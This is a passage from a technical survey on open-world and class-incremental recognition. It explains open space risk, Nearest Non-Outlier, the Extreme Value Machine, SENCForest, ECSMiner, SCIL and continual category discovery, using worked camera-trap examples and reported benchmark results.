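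3. An incremental learner, which adds a scoring function for each new class without retraining the whole system.

Bendale and Boult would ideally automate all three parts, but they assume that people supply the labels. This is the only one of the four assumptions they keep. Nobody needs to know the number of classes, test items may come from outside the label set, and rejected items are the sign that something new has arrived. People label only what the classifier rejects, so the labeling effort depends on how many items it rejects and how many of those are really new.

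Researchers still use this definition. *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2026) describes the same cycle, with an "oracle" that annotates the new classes of interest. The term has also gained a second meaning. *CountGD++* (2025), a paper on counting objects in images, notes that many recent papers call a detector "open-world" if it can find objects described in a text prompt. Such a detector needs the name of the unknown class beforehand, whereas the original definition requires the detector to notice the class before anyone labels it.

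### Open space risk

A classifier trained on cats and dogs has no evidence about most of the feature space. Bendale and Boult use the term open space for the region far from every training example. Let S be a large ball that contains all the training examples, and let B_r(xᵢ) be a small ball of radius r around example xᵢ. Open space is what remains of S outside the small balls:

O = S − ⋃ᵢ B_r(xᵢ)

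The open space risk of a class's scoring function f is the share of its total positive score that lies in open space:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Suppose a dog recogniser uses a single feature, and the training dogs have values of 4, 5 and 6. With r = 1, the small balls cover values from 3 to 7. If S runs from −5 to 15, a rule that accepts everything above 4 as a dog covers a length of 11, of which 8 is open space, so its risk is 8/11, or about 73 per cent. A rule that accepts only values from 3 to 7 has a risk of zero because it covers no open space.

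Training has to balance this risk, R_O, against ordinary errors on the known classes, R_E, so it minimises R_O + λR_E, where λ sets the weight of the errors. Bendale and Boult prove that a threshold can reduce R_O to any chosen level if the score combines functions that decrease with distance from the training examples. They concede that a recogniser with zero R_O may hardly generalise beyond those examples.

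### Nearest Non-Outlier

Their own algorithm, Nearest Non-Outlier, adds a cut-off distance to nearest class mean.

1. From the initial classes, it learns a matrix W that transforms the features so that nearest class mean makes fewer errors.
2. It chooses a distance τ. For this it treats some of the initial classes as unknown, looks for the τ that best handles both groups, repeats the search with other splits and takes the average.
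3. For a new item x, it computes a score for every class i with mean μᵢ:

   fᵢ(x) = (1/V) · (1 − ‖Wᵀx − Wᵀμᵢ‖ / τ)

V is the volume of a ball of radius τ. It is the same for all classes, so it doesn't affect any decision. If no score is above zero, the algorithm answers "unknown". Otherwise, it chooses the class with the highest score. After people label the rejected items, the algorithm computes the mean of each new class and adds it to the list, leaving W and τ unchanged.

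In the garden camera example from an earlier section, the means are (2, 6) for cats and (7, 2) for dogs. Suppose the features are untransformed and the threshold τ is 3. A photograph at (6, 3) is 1.4 from the dog mean and 5 from the cat mean, so the answer is "dog". A photograph of a badger at (12, 10) is 9.4 from the dog mean and 10.8 from the cat mean. Both distances exceed 3, so the answer is "unknown". When somebody labels that photograph "badger", (12, 10) becomes the first badger mean.

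The foxes from the earlier example are harder to reject. The one at (6, 5) is 3.2 from the dog mean, so the camera only just rejects it. The one at (7, 4) is closer than 3, so the camera labels it a dog and no person sees the photograph. A smaller τ would catch this fox but reject more dogs.

A low open space risk does not protect against such foxes, since they lie close to the training examples. The matrix W can make this worse if it reduces the number of features, because two items that differ only in a discarded direction get the same score, however far apart they were. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that the risk in the original space may grow exponentially with the number of missing dimensions.

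### A softmax threshold on the same example

It might seem simpler to turn the distances into probabilities with softmax and reject items with low confidence. If dᵢ is the distance to mean i, the usual formula is

pᵢ = exp(−½dᵢ²) / Σⱼ exp(−½dⱼ²)

The dog at (6, 3) has squared distances of 2 to the dog mean and 25 to the cat mean, so its probability of being a dog is 99.999 per cent. The badger's squared distances to the same means are 89 and 116, and its probability of being a dog is 99.9999 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference between the two squared distances, which is larger for the badger (27) than for the dog (23).

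A confidence threshold of 99 per cent would reject only a strip about 1.4 wide, midway between the two means, and accept everything on either side as a cat or a dog, however far away. The open space risk approaches 100 per cent as the ball S grows. Each new class also changes the sum in the denominator, so a threshold chosen for two classes has a different effect with three.

Bendale and Boult also tested nearest class mean with a softmax threshold on ImageNet. It did about as well as nearest class mean with no rejection, and much worse than Nearest Non-Outlier.

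### The ImageNet test

For their main test, Bendale and Boult set aside 500 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as unknowns, which the system would never learn. In one experiment they learned W and τ from 50 classes and then added 50 at a time, up to 200. In another they started with 200 and added 100 at a time, up to 500. Each test combined the classes learned so far with 100, 200 or 500 unknown ones.

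With 500 learned and 500 unknown classes, Nearest Non-Outlier's accuracy was almost 74 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of nearest class mean, which gets every unknown image wrong. It did about as well on this mixed test as nearest class mean did on the learned classes alone. Nearest class mean's accuracy on those classes was low, because the experiments used image features from before deep networks. *Online Open World Recognition* (De Rosa, Mensink and Caputo, 2016) reports an accuracy of 19 per cent for nearest class mean on 500 classes of the same collection, without any unknown classes.

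Accuracy on a mixed test can also mislead. If half the images show unknown classes, a classifier that rejects everything is right half the time. De Rosa and colleagues avoid this in one of their experiments by combining the accuracy on known items, A_k, with the accuracy on unknown items, A_u, in a harmonic mean:

2 A_k A_u / (A_k + A_u)

A classifier that rejects everything scores zero on this measure.

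### A separate boundary for every example

Nearest Non-Outlier draws a ball of the same radius around every class mean, whether the class is compact or spread out. *The Extreme Value Machine* (Rudd, Jain and colleagues, 2015) criticises it for ignoring how the examples are distributed. The paper's method gives each training example its own boundary, which depends on how close the other classes are.

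1. For a training example xᵢ, it finds the nearest examples of other classes and halves their distances. The halfway point is where a boundary between the two examples would lie.
2. It fits a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, to these half-distances. The reason comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. Under mild conditions, the smallest of many such distances follow a Weibull distribution, much as averages follow a bell curve.
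3. The fit provides a scale λᵢ and a shape κᵢ. The probability that a new item x lies within the boundary of xᵢ is

   Ψᵢ(x) = exp(−(‖x − xᵢ‖ / λᵢ)^κᵢ)

4. A class gets the highest probability among its examples. If no class reaches a threshold δ, the answer is "unknown".

With a scale of 2 and a shape of 4, the probability is 94 per cent at a distance of 1, 37 per cent at 2 and 0.6 per cent at 3. The farther an example is from the nearest other class, the larger its scale.

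To save memory, the method drops any example that another example of the same class already covers with a probability of at least 50 per cent. After 200 ImageNet classes, it had kept 74,845 of 255,224 examples, whereas Nearest Non-Outlier would have kept 200 means, one for each class.

Rudd and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test using features from a deep network. They started with 50 known classes and ended with 200, and included up to 200 unknown classes. The Extreme Value Machine was more accurate than Nearest Non-Outlier at every stage, and its lead tended to grow as they added classes.

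The theory does not determine how many of the nearest examples count as extreme. A search on the training data chose 33,998, about half of the first batch, which is hard to reconcile with a theorem about the smallest values. Rudd and colleagues call the number surprising and suggest that a space with 4,096 dimensions has many more directions in which a boundary can lie. The halfway rule can also lead a model with few labels to accept unknown items. If a camera is trained only on cats and dogs, the boundary of "dog" lies about halfway to the cats, and a fox may well fall on the dogs' side of it.

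### A threshold that adjusts itself

Nearest Non-Outlier learns W and τ from the initial classes and never changes them, although later classes may need other values. De Rosa and colleagues update both after every labelled example. Their confidence in a class is

C = exp(−d / 2θ)

where d is the squared distance to the class mean under the current W, and θ is a scale that also adapts to the data. The rejection threshold t is the average confidence in the correct class since the last new class appeared. After the n-th labelled example since then, it becomes

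t ← (1 − 1/n) · t + C/n

When another new class arrives, the threshold resets to zero and the average starts again. If the next three examples have confidences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, the threshold is 0.8 after the first and 0.7 after the second and third. Because the threshold is an average, a good share of known items will fall below it, and the classifier will wrongly reject them as unknown. Just after a reset, the threshold is zero, so the classifier rejects nothing.

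On 500 ImageNet classes with no unknown ones, nearest class mean reached 24 per cent when W was updated continually, compared with 9 per cent when W came from only the first 20 classes.

The moving threshold was less successful. De Rosa and colleagues ran a stream with 100 known and 100 unknown classes, and the online version of Nearest Non-Outlier gave both kinds almost the same average confidence. They concluded that a good threshold was almost impossible to find. A variant that covers each class with many small balls, rather than representing it by one mean, separated known from unknown classes. Their procedure also supplies the true label of every training item, so it does not reduce the work of labeling.

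### Errors passed from one step to the next

Most of these experiments give the learner correct labels for its new classes. *OpenHAIV* replaces the human labeller with an algorithm that groups similar images. It connects detection, grouping and updating in one system, so mistakes in one step affect the next.

The test used aerial and satellite images. The network first learned 94 classes with labels and reached 91.3 per cent accuracy. It then received a mix of unlabelled images from those classes and 95 new ones. The table shows, in percentages, the detector's accuracy on unknown images, followed by the final accuracy on all 189 classes with three updating methods. LwF, or Learning without Forgetting, uses distillation without stored images.

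| Detector | Unknown images | LwF | Elastic weight consolidation | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 55.0 | 42.1 | 28.9 | 50.3 |
| Highest raw score | 63.9 | 44.1 | 29.8 | 51.3 |
| ViM, which also uses the features | 60.0 | 43.5 | 31.3 | 33.8 |

If all classes were equally common in the test, a network that kept its accuracy on the old classes and learned none of the new ones would score about 45 per cent. Only two of the nine combinations scored higher, by five or six points.

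*OpenHAIV* attributes the drop to noise in the new classes, meaning images that the earlier steps sorted wrongly. This is plausible, but the experiment has no run with correct labels, so it cannot show how much of the loss is due to noise and how much to ordinary forgetting. A better detector did not reliably help. ViM detected unknown images better than softmax confidence did, yet iCaRL ended more than 16 points lower with ViM. The choice of updating method usually made a larger difference than the choice of detector.

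*OpenCML* (Parmar and Thakur, 2025) applies a similar sequence to text. Its system groups the sentences it rejects and names each group with keywords from those sentences. Over four rounds, the highest average accuracy was 82.5 per cent and the lowest was 65.9.

### Five labels for a new welding fault

When people can provide labels, a few can be enough to learn a new class if it is distinctive. In *Adaptive Unknown Fault Detection and Few-Shot Continual Learning for Condition Monitoring*, Eslaminia, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a machine that joins metal parts with ultrasonic vibrations. Its tool can be new, worn or damaged, and the metal surface can be clean, contaminated or polished, which gives nine conditions, with 30 welds each. A small network learned from sensor readings to recognize the six conditions with a new or worn tool, and the three with a damaged tool served as unknown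 faults.

For each known condition, the detector finds the main directions in which the network's hidden features vary. It accepts a weld for that condition if the weld lies within three standard deviations of the average in each of these directions. If it accepts the weld for none of the conditions, it labels the weld an unknown fault. The detector flagged every weld made with a damaged tool as unknown, and the network classified 94 per cent of the known welds correctly, for an overall accuracy of 96 per cent.

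To add a fault class, Eslaminia and colleagues froze the first two hidden layers, added a unit to the output layer and retrained the rest. Each old condition had about 25 examples and the new fault had five. Accuracy on unseen welds was 98 per cent, and all the errors were confusions among the old conditions. The result is less informative about forgetting, because the factory can keep and reuse its few old examples.

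Adding three faults at once was harder. With only a few labelled examples of each, accuracy fell, mainly because the network confused the new faults with one another. Even the best threshold cannot prevent this confusion, because it arises after the faults have been detected. With fewer labels, the results also varied more across 20 repetitions with different examples.

Eslaminia and colleagues also tried to save the inspector time by grouping similar unknown welds first. Only 72 per cent of the welds belonged to the most common condition in their group (a measure called purity), so an inspector who gave each group a single label would mislabel the other 28 per cent. Five carefully checked welds per fault would be a safer basis for the update.

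### What people had to label in Gorongosa

Labelling is quick once somebody has gathered images of the new class. *OW-CLIP* (2025), a system in which people help train an object detector, needed about 4 minutes of annotation for a simple class and 6 to 9 for a complex one. Finding those images among everything else the classifier rejects can take far longer.

Miao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images*, measured this on images from motion-activated cameras in Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique. Their network first learned 26 classes, then received images from 41. Its confident answers were used as labels, and the remaining images were passed to people. The confidence score uses log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ), where sᵢ is the score of class i. Unlike softmax, this quantity falls when all the scores fall together. The fox scores of 4, 1 and 0 from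 the first section give 4.1, and lowering them all by ten gives −5.9.

People had to label 21.3 per cent of the second set of images. The updated network reached an average per-class accuracy of 77.2 per cent, compared with 75.8 per cent for ordinary retraining with every image labelled by hand. On the 15 new classes, the updated network reached 68.1 per cent and ordinary retraining 63.9 per cent.

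The detector passed 75.7 per cent of the images of new classes to people. The other quarter were mislabelled as old classes and went into the next round of training with those labels. In an earlier test, 90.1 per cent of unfamiliar images were detected, compared with 59.3 per cent for softmax confidence. But Miao and colleagues had already tuned the network on other images from those unfamiliar categories, so 75.7 per cent is a better guide to how well it detects animals it hasn't been tuned on.

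They then ran the system on 623,333 new images from the same park. The system again passed 21.3 per cent to people, or about 133,000 images. Miao and colleagues estimate that an expert needs 200 working days to label a million images, so the 133,000 would take about 27 days, compared with 125 for the whole set. Two experts checked 1,000 of the labels the system had accepted on its own and found 88.6 per cent correct. At that rate, about 56,000 of the accepted labels were wrong.

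The new images included two species the network had never learned, African wild dogs and leopards. It flagged 20 of the 24 wild dog images and 4 of the 5 leopard images, whereas a random selection of the same size would have contained about six of these 29 images. But only about one in 5,500 of the images people had to check showed a new species. Many of the others showed known animals that were in the dark, far away or partly hidden. Labelling these also improves the classifier, but it would be a lot of extra work for a park that only wanted to find new species.

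How much other projects reduce annotation depends on their aims. *ShadowWolf* (2025) cites an earlier camera project that reduced it by 99.5 per cent, but that project mainly tried to preselect relevant images and did not aim to adapt its detector.

### More labels, and labels from a model

Even a complete set of correct labels may not improve the classifier. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a vision-language model for plants and animals. For each wildlife camera, they retrained the model on all the labelled images so far and tested it on the following period. On 20 of the cameras, accuracy averaged 75.8 per cent without retraining and 53.2 per cent with it. Some species had very few images, and the animals and background changed from one period to the next. Training fewer weights and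 giving rare species more influence raised accuracy to 82.2 per cent with the same labels.

*Scout* (Rastikerdar, Guan and Ganesan, 2026) uses a large vision-language model, GPT-5, to label images instead of people. A small classifier on the camera has an extra output that flags animals outside its current list. The camera sends flagged images to GPT-5, which names the species. If the species is new, the system downloads public photographs of it, cuts out the animals and pastes them onto empty pictures from the same site. It then retrains the small classifier on the resulting labelled images.

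Rastikerdar and colleagues replayed recordings from 30 camera locations in three regions, starting with ten species. On species outside that list, accuracy was between 53.7 and 59.1 per cent, depending on the region. Classifiers with a fixed label set scored zero, and sending every image to GPT-5 gave between 56.5 and 65.1 per cent. A stronger model might name more animals correctly, but it can only name those the camera sends. In the New Hampshire recordings, the species the system discovered appeared 20 times on average, compared with 3 times for those it missed. Ecologists often care most about such rare species, and the detector has only a few chances to catch each one.

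## Learning emerging classes from a stream without labels

When nobody is available to name the rejected items, the classifier has to turn them into a new class by itself. Mu, Ting and Zhou (2016), in *Classification under Streaming Emerging New Classes*, describe this problem and propose a method for it, SENCForest. Training starts with labelled examples of a few known classes. After that, the classifier receives a stream of unlabelled items in which new classes appear from time to time. The problem makes four demands:

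1. No true labels arrive after the initial training.
2. The classifier must answer for each item immediately.
3. It must not store data from the stream permanently.
4. Updates must be fast.

SENCForest needs none of the four assumptions from the first section. It doesn't need to be given the number of classes, labels for the new ones or notice of their arrival, and the test can include unfamiliar items. It does assume that all the items it rejects between two updates belong to one new class.

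### Random cuts and short paths

The method builds on isolation forest, an older technique for finding unusual items. Its trees choose their tests at random, unlike the streaming trees described earlier, which use labelled examples to choose them. The method grows each tree as follows.

1. It starts with 200 randomly chosen training items.
2. The method picks a random feature and a random cut point between the lowest and highest values of that feature.
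3. It repeats this on both sides of the cut, and forms a leaf wherever fewer than ten items remain.
4. Each leaf records how many items of each class it contains.

An unusual item tends to reach a leaf after a few cuts, because a random cut easily falls in the empty space around it. An item in a dense region needs many more. The number of cuts it takes to reach a leaf is called the path length, and a short path indicates an unusual region.

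Odd members of known classes also have short paths, so path length alone cannot identify a new class. SENCForest therefore adds two steps. First, it lists the path lengths of all the leaves in a tree in ascending order and splits the list into a short part L₁ and a long part L₂. It chooses the split that minimises

|σ(L₂) − σ(L₁)|

where σ is the standard deviation. Leaves in the short part count as unusual regions, and the rest as normal ones. Second, it draws a ball in each unusual region, centred on the mean of the training items there and just large enough to contain them all. An item inside the ball is an odd member of a known class, and an item outside it belongs to a new class.

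### A fox in one tree

Suppose the garden camera measures shoulder height and tail length in centimetres. A small tree built from the measurements of 70 cats and dogs has three leaves at a path length of 2 and eight at a path length of 5. Splitting the path lengths between 2 and 5 gives two groups with no spread in either, so the three leaves with short paths become the unusual regions.

A fox arrives with a shoulder height of 38 and a tail length of 40. The first cut sends animals with tails longer than 33 to the right, and the second sends those with shoulder heights below 50 to a leaf. That leaf contains three long-tailed cats from the training data, at (26, 34), (28, 35) and (27, 36). The ball around their mean, (27, 35), has a radius of 1.4. The fox is 12.1 from the mean, which is outside the ball, so this tree votes for "new class". Another long-tailed cat, at (27.5, 34.5), is only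 0.7 from the mean, so the tree votes for "cat".

The forest has 100 trees and outputs the answer with the most votes. In some trees the fox may land in a normal region. Normal regions have no balls, so such a tree votes for the most common class there, however far the fox is from the training animals. A fox with measurements much like a dog's will land in normal regions in most trees, and the forest will not detect it as new. Zhou (2022) acknowledges in *Open-environment Machine Learning* that it is not always possible to tell a new class from odd members of known classes. The method works only if the new class is more abnormal than those odd members.

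### From a full buffer to a new class

SENCForest puts rejected items in a temporary buffer, which holds 250 items in most of the experiments. When the buffer is full, SENCForest gives all the items in it the same new label, such as "new animal 1", and updates every tree.

1. The tree takes 200 random items from the buffer and passes them down to its leaves.
2. In each leaf that receives any, the method adds pseudo-examples, which stand in for the deleted training data. They are copies of the leaf's mean, one for each training item it recorded, with the same class labels.
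3. It grows a small random tree from this mixture and puts it in place of the leaf. If the mixture has fewer than ten items, it only updates the leaf's class counts.
4. It recalculates the path-length threshold.

Suppose 20 foxes reach the leaf with the three long-tailed cats. The method adds three "cat" examples at (27, 35), and a random cut at a shoulder height of 33 might then separate these examples from the foxes. No cut can separate the three examples because they are all at the same point. Mu and colleagues conclude that the update does not change predictions for known classes.

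This is strictly true only for animals exactly at the mean. If the cut falls at 27.5, the copies stay on the cats' side, but the real cat with a shoulder height of 28 is grouped with the foxes. This risk is small when the new class is far away. A ball drawn around identical copies would also have a radius of zero and exclude almost every real cat, so an implementation needs to keep the old radius.

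To limit memory use, a forest stops growing once it has learned a set number of classes (three in the experiments), and the method starts another forest. An item counts as new only if every forest classifies it as new. Otherwise, the method uses the prediction of the forest with the largest share of trees in agreement. When there is no room for another forest, the method removes one that has classified every item as new for a long time. If there is no such forest, it removes the one that has recognised the fewest items recently.

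Retiring a forest is a deliberate form of forgetting. Mu and colleagues used a long stream of handwritten digits with twelve emerging classes, some of them digits that had dropped out earlier. When the first forest retired, the number of known classes fell from nine to seven because three classes disappeared and one arrived. A retired class that returns has to go through the buffer again.

### The test on five datasets

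The main experiment used five datasets: an artificial one with four overlapping clouds of points, network connections, forest types, human activities recorded by phone sensors, and MNIST. Each stream began with two labelled classes, with 500 examples of each for the real datasets. The first 1,000 items came from these two classes and one new class, in equal shares. The next 1,500 came from those three and a second new class. The artificial streams were twice as long. Mu and colleagues repeated this ten times per dataset with randomly chosen classes.

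They used two measures. The F-measure combines the share of new items that the method detects with the share of its "new class" answers that are correct. The second measure is

EN_Accuracy = (Aₙ + Aₒ) / N

where Aₙ is the number of new-class items it identifies correctly, Aₒ the number of known items it classifies correctly and N the total number of items.

Most competing methods paired a novelty detector with a support vector machine, a standard classifier. They received true labels for everything in their buffers and kept their training data. One of them, LACU-SVM, also received additional unlabelled data. SENCForest had none of these advantages, yet it had the highest F-measure on all five datasets. Its lead was statistically significant except against LACU-SVM on MNIST and against ECSMiner, a method that uses delayed labels, on forest types. SENCForest and a version that used its detector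 but classified with a support vector machine had the highest EN_Accuracy on every dataset. LACU-SVM came second on three datasets.

The balls seem to help detect new classes, since an ordinary isolation forest did worse on all five datasets, and significantly worse on four. Some other comparisons are weaker evidence, because Mu and colleagues suspect that two of the detectors did badly because the search for good settings was too narrow.

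The streams also suit the method because the new class appears often. It makes up about 333 of the first 1,000 items, so a perfect detector would fill its 250-item buffer after about 750 items, before the second new class arrives. A camera visited by two foxes a week would take almost two and a half years to fill the same buffer. Zhou notes that the model is usually updated long after a new class is first detected, and that some later work tries to learn from fewer examples.

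In the long digit stream, SENCForest kept its accuracy while LACU-SVM and ECSMiner got worse. Supplying true labels for half or all of the buffer improved SENCForest, which suggests that some of its own labels were wrong.

### ECSMiner and delayed labels

Labels often arrive after a delay. A bank, for example, may learn that a card payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains. *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints* (Masud, Gao and colleagues, 2009) presents ECSMiner, a classifier designed for this situation. The true label of each item arrives after a delay T_l, and ECSMiner must classify the item within a shorter time T_c. If T_c were longer than T_l, it could wait for the label.

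ECSMiner trains a classifier on each chunk of 2,000 labelled items and keeps the best six. Each classifier also summarises its training data as about 50 clusters, with a centre and a radius. If an item lies inside a cluster of any classifier, ECSMiner answers immediately. Otherwise the item goes into a buffer, where the method checks whether it resembles the other rejected items. Let D_out be the item's average distance to its q nearest neighbours in the buffer, and D_known its average distance to the q nearest members of the closest known class. The score is

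(D_known − D_out) / max(D_known, D_out)

A fox at a distance of 2 from the other rejected animals and 6 from the nearest dogs scores 0.67, while an unusual dog at a distance of 5 from the rejected animals and 3 from other dogs scores −0.4. ECSMiner declares a new class only if all six classifiers find more than q items with positive scores, where q is normally 50.

It also removes an item from the buffer if more than 2,000 further items have arrived since, if an updated classifier now covers it, or if its label arrives and is a known class.

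On the forest-type data, with labels arriving after a delay of 1,000 items (T_l) and up to 400 items allowed before classifying each one (T_c), ECSMiner missed only 15 of the 12,226 new-class items among the first 100,000. Longer label delays increased errors because the classifiers were more out of date. Allowing more time to classify each item reduced the number of missed items.

Mu and colleagues found that ECSMiner did significantly worse than SENCForest on four of five datasets by either measure, even though ECSMiner had labels. They ran ECSMiner with chunks of 250 items, 5 clusters and a q of 5. Their main streams had only 2,500 items, little more than one chunk of the size Masud and colleagues preferred. They report that their ECSMiner results agreed with the original ones on the two datasets used in both studies. The comparison is therefore better evidence about short streams than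 about the long ones for which Masud and colleagues designed the method.

### False alarms in the buffer

When its buffer is full, SENCForest gives every item in it the new label, including any unusual cats and dogs. The damage depends on how common the new class is. The table assumes a detector that catches 90 per cent of new items and wrongly flags 10 per cent of known items as new.

| Share of the new class in the stream | Items until 250 are in the buffer | Share of the buffer that is really new |
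|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | about 680 | 82% |
| 1 in 10 | about 1,390 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | about 2,310 | 8% |

The first row matches the start of Mu and colleagues' streams. In the last row, "new animal 1" would consist mostly of odd cats and dogs, and the camera would then apply that label to similar cats and dogs. For foxes to make up 90 per cent of the buffer when they appear in only one photograph in a hundred, the detector could wrongly reject only about one known animal in a thousand. In the Gorongosa camera project, only about one in 5,500 rejected images showed a new species, so a buffer of 250 would probably have contained none.

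Some later methods filter the buffer before training on it. SEEN (Zhu and Li, 2020, *Semi-Supervised Streaming Learning with Emerging New Labels*) still gives the whole buffer one label, but trains its classifier only on the items closest to the buffer's centre. It had the highest accuracy of five methods on four datasets, at 76 to 85 per cent, though it beat ECSMiner by only 0.1 percentage points on satellite data. SEEN also relies on a few labelled items continuing to arrive.

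*Resilient Class-Incremental Learning* (Li, Malialis and Polycarpou, 2026) describes SCIL, a method that needs no labels after the start. It combines a classifier with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an item and then tries to rebuild it. Items unlike the training data usually have larger rebuilding errors. If an item's error exceeds the largest error among the stored examples of its predicted class, SCIL puts the item in a buffer that holds 30. When the buffer is full, SCIL finds a centre that outliers hardly affect, keeps the items closest to it and trains a new model.

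In their tests on MNIST without the filter, misclassified zeros entered the buffer for the digit 2, and the examples of class 2 then formed a ring around class 0. SCIL also creates artificial examples by interpolating between real ones, which spread the error further. With the filter, class 2 was more compact and lay beside class 0.

Li and colleagues also show that overall accuracy can hide a failure to learn rare new classes. On their MNIST stream, SCIL scored 97.0 per cent on EN_Accuracy, and a version that never learned after its initial training scored 96.9. Most items showed a familiar digit, so missing the new ones lowered this score only slightly. The geometric mean of the per-class accuracies, which is low if any class does badly, was 0.92 for SCIL and 0.21 for the version that stopped learning.

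Both filters work only if most of the buffer belongs to the new class. If only 8 per cent of the items were foxes, the centre would lie among the odd cats and dogs, and the filter might well remove the foxes. *StreamSoNG* (Wu, Keller and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by searching the list of rejected items for a compact cluster and declaring a new class only when the cluster is large enough, instead of treating a full buffer as a class. It then removes the cluster's items from the list and leaves the rest, so scattered false alarms can stay there without becoming training data.

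### Foxes and badgers in one buffer

If foxes and badgers both appear before the buffer is full, SENCForest learns them as one class. Mu and colleagues report that the method did as well on streams with two new classes per period as on streams with one, but they treated the two as a single new class, so the method did not have to tell them apart. When the distinction matters, they suggest dividing the buffer with a clustering algorithm before the update.

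ECSMiner has the same limitation until labels reveal the separate classes. SCIL's filter can make the problem worse. If the buffer contains 20 foxes and 10 badgers, the badgers may be farthest from the centre, and the filter would discard a real new class as noise. StreamSoNG can find one cluster and leave the other for later, as long as the two do not overlap.

*Semi-supervised deep architecture for classification in streaming data with emerging new classes* treats telling new classes apart as a fourth task, alongside detection, classification and updating, and describes existing methods as poor at it. Li and colleagues compared SCIL with two recent methods that cluster unknown items, OCGCD (2024) and UDOR (2025). On MNIST, these two methods had geometric means of 0.54 and 0.31, far below SCIL's. But the classes in that stream arrived one at a time, so the ability to separate new classes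 did little to raise a method's score. The next section covers methods designed to separate them.

### Distances between raw images

SENCForest splits the data on one feature at a time and measures plain distances to the centre of a ball. This is reasonable for a table of body measurements, but in a photograph each feature is the brightness of one pixel. If a fox moves a few steps to the left, thousands of pixels change, and the new photograph may be farther from the earlier one than from a photograph of a dog standing where the fox is now.

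*S2OSC* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports that SENCForest was 21.5 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10 and 35.8 per cent on MNIST, while the paper's own method, which trains a deep network, reached 84.7 and 98.5 per cent. Part of the gap may come from the experimental set-up, because an ordinary isolation forest scored 63.2 per cent on MNIST in the same comparison. Mu and colleagues had found it worse than SENCForest. Pixel distances are also less of a problem for centred digits. In Li and colleagues' MNIST test, a method combining an isolation forest with distances to class centres had a geometric mean of 0.95, higher than SCIL's, although its EN_Accuracy was only 68.8 per cent.

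Learned features don't fully solve the problem, because a network trained on cats can still give an unfamiliar dog features similar to a cat's. Yang and colleagues' method therefore picks out the most distinctive unknown images from an unlabelled pool and retrains the network on the whole pool. This improves detection, but the classifier can no longer classify images immediately. For streams, they ask people for the true labels of the detected images so that labelling errors don't accumulate. *Learning Adaptive Embedding Considering Incremental Class* (2020) also trains a deep network and requests true labels before each update.

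SCIL learns its own features and still needs no later labels. When Li and colleagues gave its classifier raw data instead of learned features, performance dropped sharply as new classes appeared. But SCIL keeps up to 1,000 recent examples of the most common class and 30 of each other class, so it only loosely meets the requirement to avoid permanent storage. Zhou's suggestion to find a better feature space first could also apply to SENCForest. A pretrained extractor could supply the features, as it does for class means, if it separates the new animals from the old ones.

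### When the old classes change

A detector can also mistake a change in an old class for a new class. If the neighbourhood's dogs start wearing winter coats, photographs of them may fill the buffer. Mu and colleagues left this kind of drift to future work. SCIL retrains at regular intervals on recent items, using its own predictions as labels. Li and colleagues apply the filter only when a new class forms, because frequent filtering could remove examples that show how an old class has changed. In one of their streams, the geometric mean of KNNENS, a nearest-neighbour method from 2022, fell to zero after the first drift.

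*Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (Komorniczak, 2026) introduces OWADD, a method that handles drift and new classes with two copies of one autoencoder. OWADD reduces each item to a single number, its reconstruction error, so it can store up to 1,000 past errors instead of the items. To detect drift, it draws 30 stored and 30 current errors, tests whether the current ones are significantly larger, and repeats this 15 times. If more than 30 per cent of the tests are significant, it signals drift and retrains the first copy. The second copy flags items as unknown if their errors were rare among the known classes.

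OWADD avoids computing distances between items with many features, but it relies on a single number, the error, so it cannot distinguish a fox from a badger if both have the same error. It also does not learn the new class by itself, because the second copy retrains only after someone confirms that the class is new. Until then, that copy remains trained on dogs without coats. Komorniczak tested the recognition of new classes only on streams without drift, so the results do not show how often OWADD would flag a dog in a winter coat as an unknown animal.

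## Discovering and counting several new classes at once

If foxes and badgers turn up in the same week, SENCForest puts them in one buffer and learns them as one class. Continual category discovery tries to learn them as separate classes. The learner starts with labelled photographs of some classes and then receives unlabelled photographs in batches, which usually mix several new classes with old ones. After each batch, it has to recognise all the classes so far, including those it found itself.

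Nobody labels the new classes, so the second of the four assumptions no longer applies, but the other three mostly still do. In the standard tests, every batch contains new classes, so the arrival of a batch signals that there are new classes to find. Most researchers also give the learner the number of new classes and test it only on classes from the batches so far.

### The two branches of Grow and Merge

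Classifying known animals takes only the features that separate them, like the unicorn's horn in an earlier section, but finding unknown ones takes many different features. *Grow and Merge* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a network with two branches, both copied from a network trained on the labelled classes. The static branch never changes, and the dynamic branch learns from each batch.

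In the growing phase, the method looks for new classes.

1. It measures how far each photograph lies from the nearest class mean. Photographs beyond a fixed distance count as new.
2. It compares the new photographs in pairs. Two photographs count as similar if the same few features have the highest values in both.
3. An extra output layer, with one unit per new class, learns to put similar photographs in the same group.

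If the output layer assigns two photographs the group probabilities c and c′, the chance that both photographs belong to the same group is the dot product c·c′. For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), this is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The error is −log 0.74, or 0.30, if the pair is similar, and −log 0.26, or 1.35, if it is not.

The merging phase joins the new classes to the old ones.

1. In each group, the method drops the half of the photographs that lie farthest from their neighbours, since these are the likeliest mistakes.
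2. It stores a few typical photographs of each group under a provisional label. Training then pulls the stored photographs of every class towards their own mean and away from the other means.
3. It averages the two branches weight by weight, with the static branch counting for 99 per cent. A weight of 0.50 in the static branch and 0.90 in the dynamic one becomes 0.504.

The method protects the old classes with the stored photographs, the averaging, and a distillation term that keeps the features of the two branches close. At test time it needs only the merged branch, which assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean, as iCaRL does.

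### Scoring groups that have no names

A discovery method returns groups numbered 1, 2 and 3, so nobody can check its answers directly against the word "fox". Researchers use clustering accuracy instead. They match each group to a different true class, in whichever way gives the highest score:

ACC = maxₚ (1/M) Σᵢ [yᵢ = p(gᵢ)]

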